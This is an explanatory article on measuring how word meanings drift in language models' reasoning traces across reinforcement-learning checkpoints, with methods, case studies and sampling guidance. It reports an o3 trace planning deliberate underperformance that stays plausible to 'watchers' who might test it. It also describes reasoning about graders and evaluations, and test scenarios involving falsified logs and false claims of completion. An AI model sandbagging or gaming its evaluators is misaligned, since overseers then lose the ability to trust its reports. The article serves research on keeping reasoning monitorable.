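# Detecting changes in word meaning in model reasoning across training checkpoints

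## What the method measures, and the background it needs

Lexical semantic change detection finds which words differ in meaning between two bodies of text, and by how much. Linguists built its methods for historical text. *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations* (Giulianelli, Del Tredici and Fernández, 2020) gives the example of *girl*, which in the fourteenth century meant a young person of either sex, and *boy*, which meant a male servant. The same methods can compare text that a language model writes at two points in its training.

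Suppose researchers save one copy of a model early in training and another late in training, then give both the same tasks. Both copies write "watchers" once in every 10,000 words of their reasoning. In the early copy's reasoning, the watchers are people in the task's story, such as a crowd at a match. In the late copy's reasoning, they are whoever grades the model. Counting the word would not reveal this change, because it is equally frequent in both. This example is invented and simplified from a real case. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports a similar shift in the meaning of "watchers", but there the word also became more frequent.

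### Traces, checkpoints and a reward on the answer

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. If researchers give successive checkpoints the same problems and keep the traces, they have a series of texts in time order. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) treat such a series just as a historical linguist treats dated documents.

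The training in question is outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces its own solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and the update makes the solutions that earned a reward more probable. Nobody scores the trace. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write this out for the simplest reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With $x$ for the problem, $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the correct answer, the expected reward on one problem is the probability of the correct answer:

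$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum runs over every possible trace, so a trace affects it only through the probability that the right answer follows. Two models with different traces receive the same reward if they reach the right answer equally often. A model that wrote "watchers" instead of "graders", then continued as if it had written "graders", would lose no reward.

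Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model on existing example traces and scores the probability of every word in them, so it penalizes wording that departs from the examples. Sullivan and Koller formalize this contrast by proving that the distance between a model's output and human language is bounded under supervised fine-tuning but unbounded under outcome-based RL. To prove the RL result, they blend the starting model with an artificial one that always writes the trace a human would be least likely to write and then gives the most probable answer. As the artificial model's share grows, the reward never falls, while the distance from human language grows without limit.

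A proof like this shows that drift can happen but not that RL causes it, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. They cite other work in which RL tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They hypothesise that drift arises when a task requires behaviour that the starting model lacks. They tested this on three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using one set of school mathematics problems. Other models were worse at guessing the answer from the traces of the RL-trained Llama and Gemma than from the traces of the fine-tuned versions. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems before training. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but results from three small models and one dataset don't establish how large the effect is in frontier training. Some RL recipes also penalise movement away from the starting model, which limits how far the wording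 drifts to some degree.

### Four ways a word can change

Comparing the vocabularies of two checkpoints finds new words, those absent at the first and present at the second. Methods for detecting change of meaning don't work on such words because there are no earlier uses to compare, and *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (Kulkarni, Perozzi and colleagues, 2014) keeps only the words that occur in every period. RL may introduce new words less often than people suppose. Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs of zero-RL (RL started directly from a pretrained base model, without first fine-tuning on example reasoning) whose base models lacked "wait" as a marker of second thoughts. In 17 of the runs, the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

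A word can also become more or less frequent without changing its meaning. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, Google searches for both "hurricane" and "Sandy" rose sharply in October 2012 because Hurricane Sandy struck the Atlantic coast of the United States, but only "Sandy" gained a meaning. Conversely, the "watchers" of the invented example changed meaning at constant frequency. Counts carry some information about meaning, since a word that gains a sense often gains uses as well. But *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (Tahmasebi, Borin and Jatowt, 2018) reports that in Kulkarni and colleagues' controlled tests, which replaced a known share of one word's occurrences with another word, the method based on contexts beat the one based on frequency at every share.

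A word's written form can also change during training. Kou and colleagues tracked "wait" through RL on OLMo-3, an openly released model. The share of its occurrences followed by a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, as "Wait no" and "Wait let me" became more common. Anyone who searched only for "wait" with a comma would find little change (roughly 4.4 per thousand tokens at the start and 4.7 at the end) and miss that the rate for all forms of the word rose from 4.9 to 12.4.

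The change that matters here is the fourth, a change of meaning. It may not show in the grammar either. "Mouse" gained its computing sense in the 1970s and remained a noun. One word can undergo several changes at once, so Kou and colleagues keep a separate index for each. For the uses of "wait", they group its occurrences by similar context and compare each group's share at the two checkpoints. The divergence is 0.05, where zero would mean identical shares. The divergence between two halves of the starting model's text is 0.002, so the word's uses shifted by more than chance would explain. The divergence does not show what the word came to signal.

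### Sense and reference

"Meaning" covers both sense and reference, which do not always change together in traces. A word's sense is roughly what a dictionary records, and its reference is what it points to on a particular occasion. "The coach" has one sense but refers to a different person at every club. In the invented example, "watchers" may well keep its sense, those who watch, while its reference changes from the crowd to the graders.

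Sullivan and Koller give a real trace with the same feature. In the problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges 100 dollars less a 30% discount. The RL-trained Llama model wrote that the total cost of the dog was 100 dollars, took off the discount, and gave the correct answer of 70. The price of the dog appears nowhere in the problem. The phrase "the cost of the dog" referred to the grooming bill, and there is no reason to think that "dog" or "cost" had a new sense.

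Work on human text tends to treat shifts of reference as a nuisance. *Short-Term Meaning Shift* (Del Tredici, Fernández and Boleda, 2018) compared posts from 2011–2013 with posts from 2017 in a Reddit forum for Liverpool Football Club supporters. By 2017, "stubborn" almost always described one particular coach. The detector gave the word a high score because its contexts had changed, but forum members saw no change in its meaning, and Del Tredici and colleagues count it as a false positive. Such a shift is worth detecting for someone who reads traces to learn what a model is responding to, because a reader who knows what "watchers" means but has the wrong watchers in mind will misread the sentence. However, harmless shifts of reference also score high, for instance when a new set of tasks introduces a new character.

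Human groups do something similar. In *Semantic Variation in Online Communities of Practice* (2018), Del Tredici and Fernández found that online communities develop their own conventional meanings for common words. An outsider can see that jargon is unfamiliar, but may not notice when a common word has a local meaning. "Watchers" presents the same difficulty.

### From contexts of use to a distance

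Detectors measure meaning indirectly, through the contexts in which words occur. They are based on the distributional hypothesis that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, which Del Tredici and colleagues trace to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954. Detecting change rests on the assumption that when a word's meaning changes, its contexts change too.

To measure this, researchers turn contexts into vectors, that is, lists of numbers. A toy version needs only two. Count how many of the words near "watchers" belong to the story (crowd, street, match) and how many belong to grading (score, test, reward). Suppose the early checkpoint gives 8 and 1, and the late one 1 and 8. The usual measure of how far two vectors $u$ and $v$ differ is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them:

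$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

For (8, 1) and (1, 8) the numerator is 8×1 + 1×8 = 16 and the denominator is 65, so the distance is 1 − 16/65, or about 0.75. If the late checkpoint had instead used the word in the same mix of contexts as the early one, but twice as often, its vector would be (16, 2). That points in the same direction as (8, 1), so the distance would be exactly 0. In this toy version, the distance depends on the mix of contexts and not on how often the word appears.

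Real systems learn their vectors, called embeddings, by training a model to predict words from their surroundings. Kulkarni and colleagues used 200 dimensions, none of which has a name such as "story" or "grading". Their embeddings are static, meaning each word gets one vector per period that blends all its uses. Giulianelli and colleagues instead used a language model to compute a contextual embedding for each use of a word from the surrounding text. This keeps different uses separate, which is an advantage when a word's old and new meanings are both in use.

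The assumption holds only in part. For 97 words from the Liverpool forum, Del Tredici and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the cosine distance and the judgments of 26 members on whether each word's meaning had changed. The cosine distance failed to detect the change in "shovel", for example. Supporters had begun to picture the team as a train and to tell each other to shovel coal. Because they used other words from the same metaphor, the words around "shovel" still looked like literal talk of shovels. A change in meaning could escape detection in the same way if a model discussed its graders in a reasoning trace entirely in the vocabulary of a story.

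### Whether a word changed, and how much

The field puts two standard questions, which Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, set side by side in a shared competition. One is binary: did the word gain or lose a sense? The other is graded: how do the words rank by degree of change? Their example is "cell", with these invented counts of its senses in an earlier and a later corpus:

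| | chamber | biology | phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier uses | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Later uses | 4 | 11 | 18 |

The binary answer is yes, because the phone sense goes from 0 to 18 uses. The decline of the chamber sense doesn't affect this answer, since that sense survives. The graded answer reflects every shift in the proportions. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two rows, which runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap. For "cell" it is about 0.60. The two answers can disagree. The German *abgebrüht* describes either food scalded in water or a person hardened against feeling, and *IMS at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) cites it as a word that changed strongly while its number of senses stayed the same.

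For checkpoints, the ranking comes first because nobody knows beforehand which words to suspect. Schlechtweg and colleagues could choose candidate words from historical dictionaries, but no dictionary exists for a model's traces, and OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to spot terms like "watchers". *LSCDiscovery* (2022) uses the term "discovery" for the open-ended version of the task, which is to rank every content word that the two corpora share. Discovery is harder than testing a prepared list because it requires far more predictions and no one has cleaned or balanced the words. It gives a reader of traces a short list of words to inspect by hand.

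### Why whole-text measures miss a single word

A single figure computed over all of a checkpoint's text would be simpler to track, but it would usually fail to show a change in one word's meaning. Suppose "watchers" occurs 100 times in a million words of trace, and its meaning changes in every use. An n-gram divergence compares how often each sequence of *n* words occurs in the two texts. For single words, the change has no effect because the count is still 100. For pairs, each use belongs to two pairs, so at most 200 pairs in a million, or 0.02%, can differ because of "watchers". Two samples from the same checkpoint will usually differ by far more than that.

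Perplexity also barely changes. It measures how surprising a text is to a reference model, as the exponential of the average surprise per word. Suppose each of the 100 changed uses adds 5 units of surprise (natural-log units) and each of the ten words after it adds 1 more. That adds 1,500 units over a million words, or 0.0015 per word, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 10.015. A slightly different mix of problems could move it further. Measuring the word itself would show a change in all 100 uses.

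Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift is also pooled into a single divergence over whole traces and answers. Nobody can compute it exactly, so they approximate it by showing other models the start of a trace and checking how often those models predict the final answer. The trace about the groomer reaches 70 dollars before its last line, so a model could predict the answer correctly without detecting that "the cost of the dog" meant the price of a haircut.

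## Evidence that ordinary words change meaning during training

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's metagaming study, which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published in March 2026. They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring that isn't part of the scenario it is working on. They wanted to know where in training this reasoning comes from, and while reading it they noticed that ordinary words had changed meaning.

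### Four words in o3's traces

They studied a stretch of the capabilities-focused RL behind o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The stretch ended before any safety or alignment training began, so such training can't account for the changes. For the closer analysis they used five test scenarios:

- A survey asks for private answers that will decide which upgrades the model gets. The model must then give a copy to a safety board, which refuses upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking.
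- A quiz attaches a bad consequence to a high score, such as blocking the model's deployment.
- A software task has no solution, and the model could falsely claim to have finished it.
- A log contains values above a permitted threshold, and the model could falsify them.
- A repeated prisoner's dilemma lets the model cooperate or deceive the other player.

OpenAI chose these five for technical reasons and sees no principled reason to pool them, though they cover a fair range of tasks and incentives.

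Over this stretch, the share of samples in which the model remarked that it was in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% across a wider set of alignment tests, although the model had not trained on such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the broader rise in metagaming, because in the log scenario metagaming became steadily more common while the traces stayed about the same length. The incentive in the prompt also affected reasoning about evaluation. In the quiz, such reasoning rose when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would.

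The model's vocabulary changed along with its reasoning. At each checkpoint, Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often uses of "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside the story. For example, "scoreboard" could mean an ordinary part of a repeated game or whatever records the model's performance on the test. The model rarely used any of the four words early in this stretch of training. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story.

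One published o3 trace contains a plan to give poor predictions while still looking plausible to "watchers", who might run tests. "Watchers" has its ordinary meaning here, and only what it refers to is unusual.

The meanings of other words became harder to tell apart. The late checkpoint used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably in one trace, and in another it mentioned both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" while working out how its answer would be scored. A reader who relied on the usual difference between training and evaluation would draw conclusions from a distinction the model wasn't making. OpenAI's researchers had difficulty determining even whether the model thought it was in training.

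### Why word counts did not find them

OpenAI's researchers already had a method for finding odd vocabulary: they compared each word's frequency in the traces with its frequency in general web text and looked for extreme outliers. This method picked out "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which o3 sometimes repeats in runs that make no apparent sense. It did not pick out "watchers" and the other words, so manual review was needed.

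This is probably because the method ranks words by how overused they are. An ordinary word that becomes somewhat more common will rank low, and "reward" is already common on the web. Comparing early and late checkpoints would have worked better, because all four words became more frequent. But many words become more frequent as a model's reasoning changes, and "scoreboard" might appear more often simply because the reasoning is more often about games. Someone would still have to read the words in context to learn what they referred to.

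That reading took unusual experience. A colleague of Schoen's at the safety organisation Apollo Research believes Schoen has probably read more raw chain of thought than anyone else alive, according to *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about this work. Few teams have a reader with that much experience, so most would need the short list that a ranking provides.

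"Redwood", as in the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a stranger case. When METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, the model sometimes inferred correctly that it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to Redwood. METR called the attribution incorrect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are less sure it was a mistake, because the model seems to use the name for "nearly anything AI Safety or evaluation related". In OpenAI's five scenarios, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI". Its uses varied, but most related to deception, evaluation or alignment. Some occurred where the model was recalling "similar tasks" that may never have existed.

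Because the four words were rare at first, the early shares rest on few uses. The shift could also have occurred without a change in meaning. If a model reasons more about oversight, any word that can refer to overseers will do so more often, even if the model understands the word exactly as before. A reader of late traces needs to know about the shift either way. "Redwood" is stronger evidence than these four words that the model has developed a private vocabulary, because no ordinary use of the name covers evaluations in general.

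### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised training

OpenAI followed one model through one kind of training, without a comparison model that started in the same place and trained differently. Sullivan and Koller made that comparison on small models. They define language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

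Here $x$ is a prompt, $\pi$ is the model, and $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over human responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is among people than in the model's output. Drift is therefore large when the model has become very unlikely to write what people write. The definition covers punctuation, word order, word choice and reference alike. It also covers the final answers, which creates a problem for one of the paper's theorems.

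In that theorem, Sullivan and Koller prove that for any limit on drift from human language, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. They take this to suggest that nobody can make frontier models easier to monitor without losing performance. The proof uses an ideal model that always gives the most probable correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this model assigns zero probability to some human responses, and its drift is infinite even if its traces are in flawless English.

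Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as a change in meaning. Their example is a very hard task on which people usually reason their way to a wrong answer. If a model writes the same reasoning and then gives the right answer, they argue, it must be interpreting the reasoning differently. This is a coherent way for meaning to change while the text stays the same. But the theorem doesn't show how much drift a useful gain in reward would require, and they have not yet tested it by experiment.

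Their experiment compared supervised training with RL. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and the Gemma and Qwen models separately with each method on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They used five random seeds for each model and method, for a total of 30 runs.

To measure drift, Sullivan and Koller cut each trace at ten points, from its beginning to nine tenths of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models predicted the final answer from each part without seeing the problem. A prediction counted as a success if it matched the answer the trace led to, whether or not that answer was correct. Supervised Llama and Gemma were more accurate than their RL counterparts, so Sullivan and Koller repeated the comparison using supervised checkpoints about as accurate as the RL models. For Qwen, the RL model was more accurate, so they used RL checkpoints about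 as accurate as the supervised model.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RL | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Difference with sibling runs as readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

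The last three rows give the area under a curve of RL legibility minus supervised legibility, so a negative number means readers followed the supervised traces better. The difference remains for Llama and Gemma after matching for accuracy. Qwen's result is close to zero, and about two thirds of its accuracy gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer instead of going on to invent another question.

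For the last row, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. RL-trained Llama runs were worse at interpreting one another's text than supervised Llama runs were, and the same was true of Gemma. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. This suggests that a glossary of a model's vocabulary made for one run may be unreliable for another run from the same starting point.

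The measure may favor the supervised traces because they imitate human solutions, which is probably the style most familiar to the three outside readers. An unfamiliar style could lower the score even if every word kept its meaning. The paper's examples include changes in both style and meaning. In a problem about a man buying shoes for his three children, the RL-trained Llama model writes a long, circular sentence about "the shoes for John's 3 children". The sentence is clumsy, but its words refer to what they should, so this is a change in style.

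In a problem about sheep, Seattle has 20, Charleston 80 and Toulouse 160. The same kind of model writes that the total for "Charleston, Toulouse, and Seattle" is 80 + 160 = 240, then adds Seattle's 20 and correctly answers 260. The phrase names three cities but refers to the sheep in only two of them. In a Gemma trace, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 70, but the model gives "Lily's total friends" as 100, then adds 20 to reach the correct combined total of 120. Both traces use an ordinary phrase for the wrong quantity, as when "the cost of the dog" was used for the groomer's bill.

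Sullivan and Koller present these traces as anecdotes. Any one of them could be a slip that the model recovered from, and one of the supervised Gemma traces also contains nonsensical arithmetic. An odd use would have to recur across many traces to qualify as a change of meaning, and their study didn't count uses of particular words.

Replacing a trace with one of similar length from another problem reduced the probability that RL-trained Llama gave its original answer by roughly 0.6. The traces as a whole therefore affected the answers, which makes it harder to dismiss the odd phrases in them as decoration, although the test does not isolate the effect of those phrases.

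Sullivan and Koller cite experiments from 2020 in which word meanings also shifted during training. Lazaridou and colleagues trained earlier language models to play games where one model had to identify an object for another. But those models were learning to communicate with a partner, whereas a reasoning model writes its trace for its own later use.

### Whether drift is the default

Researchers disagree about whether outcome-based RL shifts the meanings of words unless developers take steps to prevent it. Such shifts are different from illegibility, because a sentence about "watchers" can be readable even if the word has changed meaning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported illegibility in three models (R1, R1-Zero and QwQ), whose traces mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters.

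Jose's result nevertheless served as a main piece of evidence from outside OpenAI that RL makes traces hard to follow, but much of it has not replicated. nostalgebraist's *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the R1 test with the same code but a different hosting company. In the test, R1 answers 100 hard science questions three times each, and a second model rates how illegible each trace is. The average rating fell from about 4.3 to 2.3. No trace scored above 5, whereas about a fifth of Jose's had scored 7 or more.

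The new host's answers were also more accurate, especially on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, where the error rate fell from 78% to 48%. The simplest explanation is that the original host was running the model badly. The paper's author found this convincing and accepted that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, but still thought that Schoen's case for drift held up without them.

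Sceptics also argue that most odd language imitates human notes. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, becomes terser as a trace goes on, dropping verbs and shortening the names of animals in ordering puzzles. These abbreviations can use more tokens than the full words, which is evidence against the idea that the model developed them as a code to save tokens. "Dog" is one token but the model's abbreviation "Dg" is two, and one abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. The model also sometimes writes a wrong Chinese character that sounds the same as the right one. People often make this mistake when typing on a phonetic keyboard, and the model probably learned it from their text.

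Sceptics also argue that OpenAI's models are unusual. nostalgebraist describes R1's traces on hard questions as long but fluent, while o3's start out odd and soon become unintelligible. If drift were the default, sceptics would expect other companies to have run into it by following a simple training recipe without much concern for readability. They also warn against counting o3 and the GPT-5 models as independent evidence, since the later models may have learned from the earlier ones' traces. They see "watchers" as the sort of jargon that any group invents, not a new language.

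Those who think drift is the default reply that they predicted changes in the meaning of ordinary words, not a new language. The metagaming study observed such changes before safety training began. They attribute the repetitive strings of "disclaim" and "illusions" in the released o3 largely to that later safety training. If so, showing that the strings serve no purpose is not evidence about whether capabilities training changed the meaning of "watchers".

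They also dispute that legible models are good counterexamples. DeepSeek's R1-Zero received no example traces before RL, and its developers reported "poor readability and language mixing", as Sullivan and Koller note. A penalty on mixed language made the traces more readable but reduced performance. With most commercial models, outsiders can't tell how much the developer shaped the traces, either directly or by starting from an earlier model's cleaned-up reasoning. A readable trace from such a model is therefore weak evidence of what RL would have done alone.

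Sceptics fairly object that no trace could count against the drift hypothesis if illegible traces support it and legible ones show only that a developer intervened. Using models with a known training history avoids this problem, so openly documented runs are more informative here than further examples from commercial models.

One sceptic objected that the published o3 examples had been chosen for strangeness, perhaps one in a thousand, and so revealed little about typical traces. The other side replied with counts. In the earlier work that supplied OpenAI's test scenarios, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in o3's reasoning as in web text, and the odd words were more common on science questions than in tests for scheming. "Redwood" reached 0.35 occurrences per thousand tokens. The earlier paper had also printed randomly chosen traces alongside most of its selected ones.

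The sceptic conceded that the odd words were very common, but objected that the displayed traces were still a selection. The counts are enough to answer this objection for frequency, but not for meaning, because a count of "overshadow" doesn't show how the model used the word.

Sullivan and Koller found that the reasoning traces of Llama and Gemma became harder to follow after ordinary outcome-based RL in an academic laboratory, so the effect isn't peculiar to OpenAI. Qwen's traces did not, which fits the sceptics' suggestion that the starting model largely determines how readable the traces stay. In OLMo-3, whose checkpoints are public, the uses of "wait" also shifted during RL, as a later section describes. On this evidence, RL can change how a model uses ordinary words without anyone intending it, but "default" is too strong a word because the result depends so much on the starting model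 and the task.

### Six possible causes

Even where odd language is well documented, its cause is usually unknown. Several of the following six explanations could apply in the same run.

- A more useful language. The model gives a word a slightly different sense because this helps it solve problems or keeps its reasoning short. RL reinforces the new sense, and others may build on it.
- Accidental by-products. When a trace earns a reward, RL makes everything in it more probable, including words that contributed nothing. An athlete who keeps wearing the socks he won in makes the same mistake.
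- Clearing the context. A model stuck on one approach produces filler until its earlier attempts are far enough back to have less influence, then tries something else. The filler carries no message but still helps.
- Deliberate concealment. The model disguises its reasoning from people who read it. This is hard to explain when nobody scores the trace, because nothing then rewards the disguise.
- Undirected drift. Nothing holds the wording in place, so it wanders, as the speech of an isolated island community does over centuries. The new usage is no better than the old.
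- Conflicting habits. The model has learned two routines that each work alone but produce a jumble when both are active. People do something similar when they absent-mindedly put the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge.

Clearing the context and conflicting habits explain repeated nonsense better than they explain a word like "watchers", which appears in coherent sentences. Either a more useful language or undirected drift could explain "watchers", and it is difficult to tell which does. The finding that sibling runs diverge does not settle the question, because two models facing the same task could develop different but equally effective vocabularies, just as human languages use different words for the same things without being any less useful.

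Replacing the suspect words with plain equivalents would be a more direct test. If the model then solves fewer problems, the words were probably helping. Neither OpenAI nor Sullivan and Koller reports running this test on individual words. The cause of a change in use matters to anyone trying to define a flagged word, because a word whose use changed as an accidental by-product of training may have no new meaning.

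## Collecting comparable reasoning text from each checkpoint

Historical linguists have to work with whatever documents survive. If the early ones are mostly sermons and the late ones mostly newspapers, many words will seem to have changed meaning when only the kind of writing has changed. Researchers who have a model's checkpoints can avoid this by giving every checkpoint the same problems under the same conditions, so that differences between the texts come mainly from training.

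### The sampling procedure

Kou and colleagues did this for several series of OLMo-3 checkpoints. The steps below follow their protocol, with some extra record-keeping:

1. Pick a fixed set of problems, preferably ones the model did not train on, and give each an identifier.
2. Use one prompt template at every checkpoint, including the starting one.
3. Fix the decoding settings (the rules for picking each next token) and the maximum length of a response.
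4. Sample several traces per problem at every checkpoint.
5. Store each trace with its problem identifier, checkpoint, random seed and length, and record whether the model finished or ran into the length limit.
6. Separate the trace from the prompt and from the final answer.
7. Search for words in the plain text, not by token number.

The choice of problems determines which words a detector can find. For RL-Zero, the zero-RL run on OLMo-3, Kou and colleagues sampled two traces per problem at each of nine checkpoints, using MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Traces from such problems contain plenty of uses of "wait", but the problems give a model little reason to mention watchers. OpenAI found its four words in scenarios where the model had something to gain or lose from an evaluation, so similar scenarios would suit a search for similar words.

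Collecting several traces per problem helps researchers tell whether a checkpoint uses a word oddly in general or only on one problem. Problem identifiers let them compare two checkpoints problem by problem, and a later section also uses these identifiers to estimate noise.

The prompt template can matter as much as the problems. The base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 10.8% of MATH-500 with the template from one RL recipe and 35.8% in the set-up that Kou and colleagues used for another. A base model that struggles with an unfamiliar template probably also writes differently, which would look like drift in a comparison with a later checkpoint. No template is neutral, because RL adapts the model to one of them. Running a second, generic template on two checkpoints, as Kou and colleagues did, gives some idea of the size of the effect.

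It also helps to check that the model reproduces its published accuracy. Kou and colleagues found that some released models did far worse than their developers had reported, so they excluded any released run that reached less than half its published accuracy or left 20% or more of its responses unfinished. The rerun of R1 described earlier supports such a rule.

OLMo-3 Think, the version with supervised training before RL, puts its reasoning between special markers, so the trace is easy to separate from the answer. RL-Zero has no such markers, but its template specifies a last line beginning "Answer:", and the trace can end there. Text after the answer can mislead a word search. For example, a search for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from one RL-trained Mistral model gave seven matches, but the genuine ones all came after the final answer and the rest were inside strings of nonsense.

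Searching for a word by its token ID fails because tokenisers split "Wait,", "Wait" and "wait" differently. Kou and colleagues therefore converted the tokens back into text and searched for every spelling, ignoring case. For an ordinary noun, researchers should also decide beforehand whether "watcher" and "watchers" count as the same word, and match whole words so that a search for "reward" doesn't also return "rewarding".

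### Why decoding settings must stay fixed

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the decoding settings determine how the software picks one. The main setting is temperature. If $p(w)$ is the model's own probability for token $w$, then sampling at temperature $T$ uses

$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay as they are. At $T = 0.6$ the exponent is about 1.67, so a token that was twice as probable as another becomes about 3.2 times as probable. Another common setting, top-p, drops the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.95, the software samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

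Small changes at each token can add up to a large difference over a whole trace. These are the rates of "wait" per 1,000 tokens that Kou and colleagues measured for RL-Zero:

| | Base | Final checkpoint | Final ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 2.5 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 5.1 | 76.5 | 15 |

Temperature hardly affects the base model's rate, but it multiplies the final checkpoint's rate by six. Someone who tested only the base model would conclude that temperature doesn't matter. They also couldn't correct for temperature afterwards, because its effect varies by checkpoint. At step 400, for example, the ratio to the base model hardly changed, from 1.58 at temperature 1.0 to 1.55 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

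At temperature 0.6, 29.1% of the final checkpoint's responses also hit the length limit, compared with 17.8% of the base's. Models get stuck repeating themselves more easily at low temperatures, which may explain part of the jump. These figures are for counts, but repetition could also change a score for meaning, because a phrase repeated hundreds of times will dominate the average context of every word in it.

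The right sampling temperature depends on which text is being studied. The *Olmo 3 7B Think* model card from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, so those settings show the text that users are likely to see. RL training may sample at another temperature. A TU Darmstadt research group sampled at 1.0 when it continued the Think run with what it describes as the default OLMo-3 settings (AIML-TUDA, *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*). Traces sampled at 1.0 are therefore closer to the ones the reward acted on. Kou and colleagues used 1.0 for RL-Zero and 0.6 for Think, and compared rates only within a series.

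Reasoning traces vary randomly even when the settings are fixed. Over six random seeds at temperature 1.0, the rate of "wait" had a standard deviation of 0.17 at the base model and 1.55 at the final checkpoint. One batch of traces may therefore describe the final checkpoint much less reliably than the base model.

### Length limits and unfinished traces

Every sampling run needs a maximum length, and a trace that reaches it stops in the middle. Unfinished traces contain more loops and abandoned attempts than finished ones, so a change in their share can look like a change in vocabulary. Kou and colleagues tested this on a small model that they had fine-tuned to write "wait", sampling 800 responses under each of three limits:

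| Limit in tokens | Unfinished | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, all responses | Finished responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 46.8% | 7.55 | 7.07 |
| 8,192 | 23.1% | 9.13 | 6.32 |
| 8,192, with an extended context window | 22.3% | 6.82 | 7.52 |

The rate varies less among finished responses, but it still varies. Dropping unfinished traces also skews the sample toward easier problems. If the late checkpoint finishes a problem that the early one never finishes, the two sets of finished traces cover different problems. A reasonable precaution is to score words twice, once on all traces and once on the finished traces of problems that both checkpoints finished at least once.

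A token limit that is long enough for one task can be too short for another. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports tests of OLMo-3 Think and its supervised version with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On one set of 1,098 prompts, only 5 traces from one model and 66 from the other finished, and on another set none did. Ai2 recommends allowing 32,768 tokens. A pilot run of a few dozen problems at the first and last checkpoints would show whether a limit is long enough before the full sample is collected.

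Another approach is to cut every trace to the same length. One measurement in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) uses only the first 4,000 tokens of each trace, although the models could write up to 32,768. This stops the longest traces from dominating the sample, but it would miss any vocabulary that appears only after the cutoff. DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations show that wording can shift as a trace goes on. Storing the position of each use lets researchers check the results with and without the cutoff.

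### How much text a word needs

The expected number of uses is simple to work out:

$$\text{uses} = \frac{\text{traces} \times \text{tokens per trace} \times \text{uses per 1,000 tokens}}{1{,}000}$$

Four traces for each of 500 problems make 2,000 traces, or 6 million tokens per checkpoint if each trace runs to 3,000 tokens. In a sample that size, a word used 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens would appear 300 times, and one used 0.005 times per 1,000 would appear 30 times. Both rates are low, since Kou and colleagues treat "wait" as practically absent below 0.05. "Redwood", which reached 0.35 in OpenAI's tests, would appear 2,100 times at that rate.

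Whether 30 uses are enough depends on how many of the word's uses have changed. If all of them have, 30 will probably show it. If only 5% have a new meaning, the chance that a sample of 30 contains none of them is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. For a sample of 300, it is less than one in a million.

This calculation assumes that uses are independent, which they aren't. Kou and colleagues found 36 occurrences of "wait" in a single solution. Thirty uses of a rare word could come from two traces that happened to take the same approach, and would then be weak evidence about the checkpoint. It helps to record how many different traces and problems a word appears in, as well as its total count. For the same reason, sampling more problems usually helps more than sampling the same problems again.

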